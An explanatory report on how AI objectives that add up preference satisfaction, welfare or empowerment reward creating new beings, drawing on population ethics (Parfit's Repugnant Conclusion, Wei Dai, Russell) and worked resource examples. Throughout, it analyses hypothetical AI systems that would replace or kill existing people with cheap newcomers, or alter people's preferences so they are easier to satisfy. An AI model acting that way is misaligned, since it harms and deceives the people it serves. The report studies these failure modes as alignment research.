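# Why AI objectives that add up preference satisfaction, welfare or empowerment reward creating new beings

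## Objectives that give every being a score and add the scores up

An AI objective is the quantity that designers build an AI system to maximize. For a chess program it might be the chance of winning, and for a delivery planner the number of parcels that arrive on time. These quantities leave out most of what people care about, so researchers who think about far more capable systems have looked for objectives that include everybody's interests. One natural design is a *summed objective*, which gives each being a score and adds the scores together. The score may measure how far the world satisfies the being's preferences, how well its life goes, or how much it can control.

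If the AI can also affect who exists, it can raise the total by creating beings that score well and need few resources, even if nobody already alive wants them. Sometimes it can raise the total further by replacing existing people with these new beings. Long before they considered AI, philosophers studied a version of this problem in population ethics, which examines choices that affect how many people live and how well. Much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

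Preference satisfaction is the most familiar score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a "preferentist" approach that they regard as dominant in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. The approach represents a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Under this approach, an AI that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and an AI that serves many should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. The simplest way to combine them is addition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the approach, partly because a total of people's stated preferences may not track their welfare. Their account of the many-person version starts from a given group of people and includes no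 rule for an AI whose actions change who is in the group.

Developers train today's deployed models to follow written guidance and human intent, not to maximise a sum over all beings. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance for its models around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and asks for good judgment, under human oversight, where instructions run out. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The problem therefore concerns objectives that people have proposed for much more capable systems with more autonomy.

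### Three kinds of score

*Preference satisfaction* is the degree to which the world is as a being wants it to be. Suppose a woman plants an oak in her village, moves abroad, and wants the tree to stand for a hundred years. If it does, the world satisfies her preference, even if she never hears of the tree again and gets no pleasure from it. The score depends only on how well the world matches what a being wants, so a being with wants but no feelings, if such a being is possible, could score as highly as anyone.

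*Welfare* is how well a being's life goes for that being. A man whose back pain lifts and who starts seeing his friends again has gained welfare, whether or not he ever wished for either. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists identify it with happiness, while others add things like friendship or achievement. On one theory welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, so the first two scores are the same. On most others they can differ, since people sometimes get what they wanted and find that their lives are no better for it.

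*Empowerment* is how much a being could bring about by its own actions. A teenager who passes her driving test gains empowerment because she can now reach any town within a day's drive, not just the school and the shops. She gains it even if she stays at home. Researchers often measure empowerment in bits, the unit of information theory.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective based on human power, which they measure by how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably. The AI system is not given people's actual goals and does not try to infer them, because goals change and an observer cannot reliably identify them. It uses a model of how people would behave if they had different goals. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores with a formula that protects the least powerful, rather than simply adding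 them up. They still expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise once such a system acts on a very large scale.

Empowerment ignores what a being actually wants, so it can be high when preference satisfaction and welfare are low. A rich, healthy widower who can travel anywhere and buy nearly anything has a great deal of power, but he may be miserable because he wants his wife back far more than he wants anything else. A contented patient in a good nursing home may have high welfare and hardly any power. Raising one score need not raise the others, so the kind of being an objective rewards creating depends on which score its designers picked.

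### The sum, and who is in it

Write $w$ for a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could turn out. Write $E(w)$ for the set of beings that exist in that world, and $s_i(w)$ for the score of being $i$ there. The summed objective gives the world the value

$$V(w) = \sum_{i \in E(w)} s_i(w)$$

An AI with this objective compares the worlds that its actions could lead to and steers towards the one with the largest $V$.

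The set $E(w)$ depends on $w$, which is easy to miss because the set hardly changes in ordinary decisions. $V$ can therefore grow either because the beings who exist anyway score higher or because the set gains members with positive scores. The utilitarianism.net article *Population Ethics* makes the same observation about sums of well-being, and adds that a gain to someone who already exists raises the total by as much as the same amount of well-being in an entirely new person.

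A hospital manager dividing a budget among the patients already on a ward faces a *fixed population*, because the same people exist however the money is spent. Adding up welfare is least controversial in such cases, at least among utilitarians. In a *variable population*, the options differ in who exists or how many exist. A government setting family policy faces a variable population, as would an AI deciding whether to run a million new digital minds.

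When the number of beings can vary, a designer also has to choose the scale's zero point, the score at which a new being adds nothing to the total. If the same ten people exist under every option, adding 5 points to everyone's score raises every total by 50 and leaves the ranking unchanged. With different numbers of people, the same shift can change the ranking. Suppose one option has ten people who score 8 each, for a total of 80, and another has twenty people who score 3 each, for a total of 60. Adding 5 points to every score changes the totals to 130 and 160, which reverses the ranking even though nobody's life is any different.

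A choice can change who exists without changing how many people exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman has an illness, and if she conceives now, her child will have a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will have a child without one, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The first child could not complain that she failed to wait, because that child would never have existed if she had. Parfit held, as most people probably would, that she should still wait. Adding up scores gives the same answer, because it compares the scores without regard to whose they are. That agreement counts in favour of adding up, but disregarding whose scores they are also allows a new being's score to make up for the loss of somebody else's.

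### Total and average utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is a standard for judging outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, not a specification for a machine. A hundred people at welfare level 10 and two hundred at level 5 both total 1,000, so on this view the two populations are equally good. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick concluded that population ought to grow past the point where average happiness is greatest, until total happiness is greatest.

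Average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people, so it ranks the hundred people at level 10 above the two hundred at level 5. Total and average utilitarianism always agree about populations of equal size, since dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change their ranking. Few philosophers accept the average view. It implies that a world containing only one person, who is constantly tortured, would improve if a million others were added in very slightly less severe torture. It can also favour adding a miserable life over adding good ones. If a hundred people are at level 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding a hundred people at level 8, all with good lives, lowers it to 9.

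The total view implies what Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of, say, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If the ten billion are at level 100, any population of more than a trillion people at level 1 has a higher total. Parfit imagines the lives in the larger population as painless and drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". He compares this population to a vast heap of milk bottles that holds more milk than any other heap, although each bottle contains a single drop. He also compares it to Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", an imaginary creature that gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Parfit thought nobody could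 really imagine one life millions of times as worth living as ours, whereas a very large number of meagre lives is easy enough to imagine.

Parfit granted that humanity could not produce Z. Each person needs a good deal of food, shelter and care before life becomes worth living, and resources spent on getting people to that threshold add nothing to the total. He regarded this as a technical limit, which he did not think could make a moral principle acceptable. An AI that could design the beings it creates might not face this limit, because it could choose how much each being needs to pass the threshold.

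Rejecting the total view does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit also reached it without assuming that totals are what matter. Suppose world A has a hundred people at level 10. World A+ has the same hundred and, living apart from them, another hundred at level 6, whose lives are well worth living and whose existence harms nobody. It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A. World B has two hundred people, all at 8.5. Compared with A+, it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. Repeating these steps often enough leads to Z. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. According to *Population Ethics*, they argue that intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable and that a life barely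 worth living is still worth living. Parfit wanted a theory that avoided the Repugnant Conclusion without other consequences just as bad, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that he had not found one.

### Creation, replacement and alteration

An AI with a summed objective could raise the total in ways that are easy to confuse with one another. In this report, a *newcomer* is a being that exists only because of what the AI did.

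In *creation*, the AI adds new beings. Suppose it runs a thousand digital minds, each with a modest positive score, on power from an unused solar farm. No existing person loses anything, and the total is higher because $E(w)$ has a thousand more members. People disagree about whether this is objectionable. A total utilitarian who scores beings by their welfare would call it an improvement, provided the minds have lives worth living.

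In *replacement*, the AI takes resources from existing beings to support new ones, or replaces the existing beings entirely. It might divert a town's electricity to the digital minds because they turn each kilowatt-hour into more points than the residents do. The residents' scores fall, but the newcomers' scores more than make up for the loss, so $V$ rises. In the extreme case, the residents die. The forum post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* rejects total utilitarianism partly because the theory permits killing someone painlessly and by surprise, so long as another person of equal happiness comes into being. Side effects such as grief and fear would count against the killing, but only as further terms in the sum.

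*Alteration* changes the beings in $E(w)$ so that they score higher, without adding or removing any. Suppose a man wants to sail around the world but cannot afford a boat. The AI could help him get one, or it could spend a few months steering his conversation and reading until he wants a quiet evening with the television instead. On preference satisfaction, the second course may score as well as the first while using far fewer resources. A ban on making new beings would not prevent this, because no new being is made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list changing preferences among the known difficulties for preference-based alignment, and note that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences have changed.

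The difference between altering a person and replacing him is one of degree. If the AI rewrote the man's memories, attachments and character as well as his ambitions, his family might say that he was gone and someone else had taken his place, and on some theories of personal identity they would be right.

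## How adding up scores rewards making new beings

An AI with a summed objective and limited resources must decide how to use each unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, a tonne of steel or an hour of computing time. It can give the unit to someone who already exists, which raises their score a little, or put it towards creating a new being, whose whole score is added to the total. Since $V$ is only the sum, the AI picks whichever use adds more. This holds whether the score measures preference satisfaction, welfare or empowerment.

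### Score per unit of resource

A newcomer that scores $s$ and costs $c$ units to make and keep yields $s/c$ per unit. For the existing people, let $W(R)$ be the highest total they can reach with $R$ units between them. Taking $c$ of those units away lowers their total from $W(R)$ to $W(R-c)$, so the AI gains by making the newcomer whenever

$$s > W(R) - W(R-c)$$

Dividing both sides by $c$ shows that the newcomer's score per unit must exceed the score per unit that the people get from the resources they would lose. They would lose the resources they can most easily spare, which usually yield much less per unit than the rest of what they have.

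Carl Shulman used a ratio of this kind in a 2012 blog post about how many "hedons", or units of pleasure, specially optimised hardware could produce per joule of energy. Knutsson (2017), a philosopher, objects that nobody has explained what a hedon is, and compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. This objection is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ratio, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Anyone who builds a summed objective has to give the AI some numerical score, and the AI can divide that score by the resources used, whether or not the score measures anything real. A badly defined score just makes it harder to predict which beings the AI would make.

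The incentive to create beings at existing people's expense needs four conditions:

- The AI can affect who exists.
- Newcomers enter the sum.
- A newcomer's score is above the zero point.
- Newcomers yield more per unit than the same units would yield for existing people.

### Ten people and a thousand units

In an example devised for this report, ten people share 1,000 units of a resource, and a person with $r$ units scores $r/(r+25)$. The score is 0 with no units and 0.5 with 25 units, and it never quite reaches 1. If the AI can't create new beings, it gets the highest total by dividing the units equally. Each person then has 100 units and scores 0.8, for a total of 8.

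Now suppose the AI can make newcomers that each need 1 unit and score 0.9. If it uses every unit on them, it gets a thousand newcomers and a total of 900, and the ten people get nothing. A person's first unit raises her score more than any later unit, but it adds only 1/26, or a little under 0.04, while the same unit used on a newcomer adds 0.9. Each newcomer scores only slightly more than each person did before, so nearly all of the increase in the total comes from there being more beings.

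The AI could also reach this outcome gradually. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines replacing one happy human with ten artificial beings that together need only the resources the human used, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. Each such replacement raises the total, including the one that removes the last human. Hong stipulates these numbers rather than predicting them. In the ten-person example, giving one person's 100 units to newcomers subtracts 0.8 from the total and adds 90, and the tenth such step raises the total by as much as the first.

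The result is less extreme when newcomers cost more:

| Cost of one newcomer | Newcomers in the best plan | Units left per person | Score per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 7 | 30 | 0.55 | 11.75 |
| 300 | 1 | 70 | 0.74 | 8.27 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 | 8 |

If making a newcomer takes fewer than 22.5 units, the newcomer yields more than 0.04 points per unit, so the people get nothing apart from any remainder too small to make another. If it takes 100 units, the same as one person's original share, the AI makes seven newcomers and stops, because an eighth would lower the people's combined score by about 1.01 points and add only 0.9. The average score across all seventeen beings is then about 0.69, down from 0.8, even though the total has risen by almost half.

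A larger budget would not help the ten people. If the AI has 2,000 units and each newcomer takes 100 to make, the best plan makes seventeen newcomers and still leaves each of the ten people with 30 units. The extra thousand units go to ten more newcomers because, once each person has 30 units, spending more on newcomers adds more to the total score than spending it on the people.

### Why an expensive newcomer can still pay

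In the example, making one newcomer raises the total as long as it requires less than about 388 units, nearly four times a person's share. Near that limit, the newcomer yields only about 0.0023 per unit, while the people's thousand units yield an average of 0.008 each. The AI still makes the newcomer because it can take a little from everyone, and the units it takes were adding very little.

The reason is diminishing returns: each further unit adds less to a person's score than the one before. The first unit adds nearly 0.04, but for someone who already has 100 units, one more adds only about 0.0016. Taking a unit from a comfortable person therefore barely lowers the total. The loss per unit grows as people have less, so creating the newcomer stops raising the total once it takes about 388 units from the ten people, rather than the 562 or so it could take if their losses stayed at 0.0016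 per unit. At 388 units, each of the ten has about 61 left and has dropped from 0.8 to 0.71. Their ten losses of 0.09 add up to 0.9, which cancels out the newcomer's score.

Newcomers can raise the total without being specially designed. Renström and Spataro give a short proof in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarianism* for ordinary people who share a fixed resource. They assume that returns diminish and that a person with nothing scores zero. If $N$ people become $N+1$, each keeps $N/(N+1)$ of their old share. Because returns diminish, each keeps more than that fraction of their old score, so the total rises. When an eleventh ordinary person joins the ten, everyone keeps about 91% of their resources and 98% of their score, and the total rises from 8 to 8.63. With a hundred people, the total is 28.6, although each person scores only 0.29. The total keeps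 rising towards a ceiling of 40 as the population grows and everyone's share shrinks towards nothing.

The economists Renström and Spataro then let the resource grow through production and investment. Even then, the policy that maximizes a plain sum of welfare in their model is for population to grow as fast as physically possible at all times.

The proof fails if a person with nothing scores below zero. The forum discussion *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* describes two opposing effects: diminishing returns favour many people with little each, while the resources needed to bring each person up to zero favour fewer people with more. If every ordinary person's score in the example is reduced by 0.25, a person needs about 8 units to reach zero. The total is then highest, at 10, with forty people who each have 25 units and a score of 0.25. The need to bring each person up to zero now limits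 the population, but only at four times its original size, with everyone at less than half the 0.55 that the original ten would have had by themselves.

Doubling the resource in this version doubles the best population to eighty and leaves everyone's score at 0.25. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, prove a general result of this kind. Their planner chooses how many people will share a resource equally and can pick any population size, including fractions. Under a summed objective, if a population is best for one amount of the resource, twice that population is best for twice the amount. The planner therefore uses all new wealth to add people, which leaves each person no better off.

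### What happens when a condition fails

If the AI cannot affect who exists and does not alter the ten people, it can do no better than the equal division, which totals 8. An AI can affect who exists by building digital minds, but also by deciding where to build housing, which influences which people are born.

Suppose instead that the AI can make newcomers but the sum leaves them out. Each newcomer then lowers the total unless it helps the ten people, and making a thousand who don't help would bring the total down to 0. The AI would still make a newcomer that uses 1 unit and grows food worth 50 for the ten people. Objectives that count only a fixed list of beings rely on this exclusion, and a later section examines them.

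A newcomer with a score below zero normally lowers the total, so the AI has no reason to create it. Renström and Spataro point out an exception. In their model, the planner weighs a new person's score against the person's consumption minus the value of their work. If the work is worth more than the consumption, the planner can gain by creating a life that is not worth living. In the ten-person example, a newcomer might score −0.1 and produce 100 units more than it uses. Each person's share would then rise to 110 units, and the ten people's total would rise to about 8.15. Subtracting the newcomer's 0.1 leaves an overall total of about 8.05, so the AI would create the newcomer even though its life is not worth living.

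The remaining condition fails when newcomers need too many resources. A newcomer who needs 500 units contributes 0.9 to the score but lowers the existing people's part of it by 1.33, so the AI makes none. This protects people only while newcomers need so many resources. An AI that expected to find a design needing fewer would have a reason to look for one. It can also make newcomers from spare resources that do nothing for existing people, almost regardless of how much each newcomer needs. Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could surpass humans in benefit per unit of resource in several ways, including sheer numbers. If they are right, at least one of those ways is likely to work.

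Existing people also differ in how much they get from a unit. A commenter on *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* observes that a total utilitarian should want to replace whoever is least efficient at turning resources into happiness. Suppose one of the ten has an illness and scores $r/(r+100)$, so she needs four times as many units as the others to reach the same score. Without newcomers, the best plan gives her about 141 units and the others about 95 each, because her gains from extra units shrink more slowly. Once newcomers can be created for 100 units each, the best plan gives her about 14 units and the others about 32 each, so she goes from receiving the most to receiving the least.

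### Why the newcomers tend to be copies of one type

Giving more resources to one being adds less and less to the total, but each new being of the same design takes the same resources and adds the same amount, even the millionth. If a plan includes two designs and one adds more per unit of resources, the AI can raise the total by shifting resources to that design until it is the only one left.

With 1,000 units, the AI could make 1,000 beings of the original design, which needs 1 unit and scores 0.9, for a total of 900. A richer kind of life that needs 4 units and scores 3 gives only 750, although each being is more than three times as well off. A minimal design that needs 0.2 units and scores 0.2 gives the highest total, 1,000, from 5,000 beings. The AI would choose the beings with the lowest scores because they yield the most per unit. Knutsson makes a similar point about Shulman's optimised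 hardware, which would produce the largest sum of pleasure and might do it with many mild pleasures instead of a few intense ones.

*Better Futures*, by the research organisation Forethought, reaches the same conclusion for moral views on which the best achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. On these views each parcel of resources contributes separately, so, barring an unlikely exact tie, one arrangement is the most "value-efficient" and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement could be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. *Better Futures* also counts a future of nearly identical, optimised lives as a possible moral catastrophe, because diversity might turn out to matter. Some writers call resources arranged to produce the most value "utilitronium". According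 to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Hedonium*, the word can cover whatever a theory treats as valuable, including satisfied preferences.

In practice, the AI might make more than one kind of being. If a design needs a rare metal, it becomes harder to build as the metal runs out, and the AI may switch to another design. If beings score well only in company, the AI would copy a whole village instead of a single being. The totals also count each copy in full, which not everybody accepts. A participant in the discussion of *Weak repugnant conclusion* thinks that millions of identical, isolated villages are worth no more than one of them. Another replies that anyone who believes this has already given up part of total utilitarianism. A designer who wanted to discount duplicates would also have to decide how different two beings must be before both count, because an AI could probably add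 small differences with very little effort.

### Whether the dead leave the sum

In the version of the example where the ten people get nothing, they die. The formula for $V$ doesn't specify whether the set $E(w)$ contains only the beings alive when the AI adds up the scores or everybody who ever lives in $w$, and the AI's behaviour can depend on which it is.

If the dead leave the sum, killing someone who scores 0.8 lowers the total by 0.8, and killing someone with a negative score raises it. Designers could accidentally make scores negative by setting the zero point too high. Suppose every score in the example drops by 1. A newcomer now scores −0.1, so the AI has no reason to make any. But each of the ten people now scores −0.2, for a total of −2. An empty world scores 0, so the AI could raise the total by killing all ten without replacing them.

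The other option is to keep everyone in the sum with a lifetime score. This sometimes gives the same result as adding up everyone's score year by year. A woman who gains 0.8 points a year and dies at forty instead of eighty misses 32 points either way. The results differ if the AI instead counts only the scores on some final date, because that total leaves out everyone who died earlier. They also differ if an early death lowers the score for the years already lived. For example, a novelist killed before she can finish the book she has worked on for decades may have a worse life overall, as well as a shorter one.

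Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, considers an AI that adds up the preferences of everyone who exists at any time in a "world-history". People whom the AI kills stay in this sum, so their wish to go on living counts against killing them. Dai still thinks such an AI might kill everyone and create people who are easier to satisfy, because the new people can outweigh that loss. In the example, even if each of the ten people killed counted as −10 instead of 0, the thousand newcomers would still bring the total to 800.

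Keeping the dead in the sum does help when replacement would raise the total only slightly. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes a case in which someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new ones, perhaps sentient machines, for a future total that may be only slightly higher. Knutsson argues that this would be right under traditional utilitarianism. In the ten-person example, replacing everyone one for one with newcomers that need 100 units raises the total only from 8 to 9, so a penalty of more than 0.1 for each death would make the replacement a loss.

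Utilitarians sometimes reply that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life, and Knutsson considers whether that reply works here. It is somewhat plausible when the killers are human, because they cause grief and fear. It is less plausible for an AI that can choose what the newcomers are like, since it could make beings that don't grieve.

With lifetime scores, there can also be a best time to kill people. A comment on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* notes that this happens if satisfying a person's preferences has diminishing returns over a life and each life takes a large fixed amount of resources to start. Suppose that raising a child takes 25 units of resources, each adult year takes 1 unit, and $t$ adult years give a lifetime score of $t/(t+25)$. With 2,100 units, the AI could support twenty people for eighty adult years each, for a total score of about 15.2. Supporting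 forty-two people for twenty-five adult years each would give 21, the highest possible total. Unless an early death itself lowers the score, the AI would end each life after twenty-five adult years and start another.

Renström and Spataro rule out such plans by assuming that their planner may slow births but may not remove anyone who already exists. They assume this because they find no basis for removal in the axioms behind their objective. An AI that only maximises $V$ has no rule against removal.

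## Preference satisfaction: beings who want what is easy to supply

Each newcomer in the ten-person example scores 0.9 on a single unit of resources. If the score measures preference satisfaction, an AI could reach that score by giving newcomers wants that are easy to supply. A woman who wants to see her grandchildren finish university needs decades of food, housing and medical care, but a being that only wants the Moon to keep orbiting the Earth needs resources only to keep itself running.

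### How the criticism arose

Preference utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In May 2007, a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether it would be much easier to change the preferences than the universe if the aim is to make the two match. DanielLC was asking about changing existing preferences and didn't mention AI or new people.

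In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 January 2010, Wei Dai considered a superintelligent AI whose objective adds up preference satisfaction across everyone who ever exists. The AI might persuade people to be content with the universe as it is, which was DanielLC's worry, or replace them with new people who are easier to satisfy. Dai also considered counting only the people alive when the AI decides, but then the AI's objective changes as people are born and die.

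Some readers found persuasion less troubling than killing. Hal Finney replied that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people, and that learning to enjoy life as one finds it is old and respectable advice. Dai answered that an AI that ran into those limits would modify people physically instead. Dai also described an AI that builds a cleverer AI to advise it on persuasion. The cleverer AI rewires the first to be perfectly satisfied with the way things are, and both shut down, leaving humanity unchanged. If the goal is to satisfy the AI's own preferences, the AI may be the easiest being to alter.

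Another commenter, Kutta, pointed out that people may prefer to keep the preferences they have. This gives the AI a reason not to alter them, but a summed objective counts that preference like any other. Satisfying the altered person's new preferences well enough for long enough would outweigh it.

The forum user Ghatanathoah later put the criticism more bluntly in *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*. The post says that an AI programmed with preference utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy, and that one programmed to maximise happiness would replace humanity with creatures that are easier to make happy. It treats this as something its readers already know, and doesn't discuss how much the creatures would need or how much the victims' wish to live would count. Both matter, since newcomers that need 500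 units each are not worth making even in the ten-person example.

Ghatanathoah's remedy is to rank kinds of creatures as well as their welfare, so that a small population with complex, humanlike values can be better than a population of simple creatures with greater total welfare. Ghatanathoah admits that this seems to lead to circular preferences. Suppose some animals have a total welfare of 100 and others a total of −75. Creating both groups seems acceptable, because the overall total is 25. Creating humans with a total of 50 instead of the happy animals should be an improvement, because humans have priority. But Ghatanathoah thinks it would be bad to create those humans alongside the animals at −75. A commenter objected to giving humans priority, because it means refusing to exchange one happy human for a trillion happy mice.

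Later writing extends the objection beyond preferences. In the 2019 post *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo asked other forum users about Knutsson's case of replacing all sentient life on Earth. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs.

### Russell on population size

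In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes machines whose only purpose is to realise human preferences, while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He treats population size as an unsolved problem for such machines. A machine with enough foresight could consider plans that lead to different numbers of people, as the Chinese government did with its one-child policy. Russell expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some of the solutions may limit or reduce the population. If the machines' calculations led to the Repugnant Conclusion, or to a tiny population of optimally happy people, humanity might regret not having made more progress on the question. Russell suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing, comparable to those that define rational preferences for an individual.

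These examples are all about how many humans there should be. Russell separately discusses preferences that are easy to satisfy, as a problem about people who already exist. Social media algorithms that maximise clicks can learn to change their users, because people with more predictable preferences are easier to serve. A rule against changing anyone's preferences would not work, since having a useful robot in the house is likely to change what a person wants. Russell suggests that machines could learn which ways of changing their preferences people accept, such as travel or debate. That would restrain an AI from altering the ten people in the example, but it gives much less guidance about new beings, who have no earlier preferences for the AI to consult.

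Russell's machines are meant to follow the current preferences of existing humans, so a digital mind would not count unless somebody widened the definition to include it. A new human would count after birth, but this gives the machine a reason to bring about the birth only if it includes the future person's satisfaction when it compares plans.

### What makes a preference cheap

The easiest preferences to satisfy are for things that are already the case. If a being wants the Moon to keep orbiting the Earth, the AI has nothing more to do once the being exists. The resources it needs for that being, $c$, are just those needed to create a system that has the preference.

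Unambitious beings are a less extreme and more familiar case. Someone who wants a dry bed, a daily meal and a game of cards needs far less than someone who wants to cure a disease. The AI has to keep supplying the bed and the meals, so an unambitious being takes more resources to satisfy than one that cares only about the Moon. Creating unambitious beings is also easier to mistake for success, because contented people with modest wants are not unusual.

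A being may also want very strongly to have been born. Niplav (2023) imagines producing such people through genetic editing, embryo selection or a new method of upbringing. If preference utilitarianism counts possible people, it seems to demand that humanity grow as fast as it can, mostly by adding people of this kind. They needn't enjoy their lives, and niplav guesses that they would not be much happier than people are now, since selecting very hard for one trait usually does little to improve another.

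Creating a being that wants to have been born is enough to satisfy that wish, which stays satisfied after the being dies. A wish to go on living would require a continuing supply of food or electricity, so an AI that adds up satisfaction over a whole world-history would do better to build beings that want to have been born and don't mind dying. It could run each one for a moment and then reuse the hardware. If each being counted in full, the total would depend on how quickly the AI could make them.

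Niplav doubts that the being with the strongest possible wish to exist would resemble a person, and suggests it might be a web of diamond the size of a bacterium. Niplav also describes a being that wants as many physical copies of itself as possible. Each new copy would add its own satisfaction to the total and increase the satisfaction of every other copy. If every copy scored one point for each copy in existence, a thousand copies would total a million points, and doubling their number would quadruple the total.

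The resources needed for each newcomer also depend on which systems count as having preferences. niplav points out that if behaviour alone determines this, every physical system has preferences, and one in equilibrium has apparently satisfied them. A pebble at the bottom of a slope would then count as a satisfied being. Designers could require memory, planning or feelings, but each newcomer would then take more resources. If the requirement raised the amount to 100 units per newcomer, the AI in the ten-person example would make seven newcomers instead of a thousand.

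A new being might not approve of its own creation. Suppose a being wants as much forest as possible left standing, and the AI has to clear 1% of the forest to build the computer that runs it. The being's preference is then 99% satisfied, which adds 0.99 to the sum. If the AI had left the forest alone, the world would have matched the being's preference perfectly, but the being would not have existed and so would have added nothing. The AI therefore gains 0.99 by doing something the being would have opposed.

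Counting every possible being's preferences in every world, even where that being doesn't exist, would end this gain, because creating a being would no longer add its preferences to the sum. But in the discussion of *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, RobinZ noted that if every logically possible set of preferences gets equal weight, they all cancel out, since each set has an exact opposite. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one could break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would like to exist. This would let the preferences of existing beings determine who should be created, which a plain sum does not do.

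### How the scale changes the design

A designer also has to decide how to turn many preferences into one score. The score could be the share of a being's preferences that are satisfied, the number that are satisfied, or a total in which stronger preferences count for more. Each of these scores favours creating a different kind of being.

Suppose each of the ten people has 1,000 equally strong wishes. With 100 units, a person gets 800 of them, which is the 0.8 of the original example. The AI can choose among three designs, each of which takes 1 unit and gets everything it wants. One has a single wish of ordinary strength. Another has 10,000 ordinary wishes, all about facts of arithmetic. The last has a single wish that is 10,000 times as strong as an ordinary one. The totals from spending all 1,000 units are:

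| Use of the 1,000 units | Share satisfied | Number satisfied | Weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people with 100 units each | 8 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Beings with one ordinary wish | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Beings with 10,000 wishes about arithmetic | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Beings with one very strong wish | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

If the score is the share of wishes satisfied, any being that gets everything it wants scores 1, however few wishes it has. Counting the number satisfied protects the ten people from beings with one ordinary wish, because even the last unit each person receives satisfies about 1.6 wishes. It doesn't protect them from beings with long lists of trivial wishes. It also requires a rule for what counts as one wish. Somebody who wants a quiet week by the sea might have one wish, or separate wishes for the quiet, the week and the sea, and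 an AI could pick whichever description scored best.

The strength of a preference is hard to compare even between two people. Russell considers Alice, who values a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or perhaps at +1,000 and −1,000. She would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick on either scale, so her choices don't reveal which scale is hers. Russell suspects that people's scales do not usually differ by very large factors, and suggests that brain measurements might help. That is plausible for humans, who have similar brains. A being designed from scratch could have a very different kind of mind, and if it has only one wish, it has no other wish to trade against that one.

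One way to limit the influence of very strong preferences is to give every being a score of 1 for the outcome it likes best and 0 for the one it likes least. No single being can then dominate the total. But a being with one easy wish scores 1 as soon as it exists, so the AI raises the total by making a great many of them.

The designer could also subtract frustrated preferences. Bradford Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* describes a theory on which the value of a person's life for that person is the sum of the values of episodes of satisfaction minus the sum for episodes of frustration. Each of the ten people would then score 800 − 200 = 600. The newcomers in the table would lose nothing, because none of their wishes is frustrated. Subtraction mostly lowers the scores of ambitious people. If one of the ten takes up astronomy and gains 1,000 more wishes that nobody can satisfy,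 she still has 800 satisfied wishes, but the share satisfied drops to 0.4. Her score after subtraction is −400, so the total would be higher if she had never been born, even if she would never willingly give up astronomy.

### Whether a created and satisfied preference is a gain

On all of these scales, a want that the AI both creates and satisfies counts as a gain. Philosophers debated this long before Dai's post. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug. The addict wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection and always has a supply at hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, provided the injection comes promptly. Over fifty years, this adds more than 18,000 strong, satisfied desires to the person's life. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction is a great benefit,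 but most people would refuse it.

Parfit's alternative is to count "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however reliable the supply, so on this view addicting them would not benefit them. Counting global preferences works well against altering existing people, but creating new beings is harder to rule out this way, because the AI could design a being with a global preference for exactly the life that being will have.

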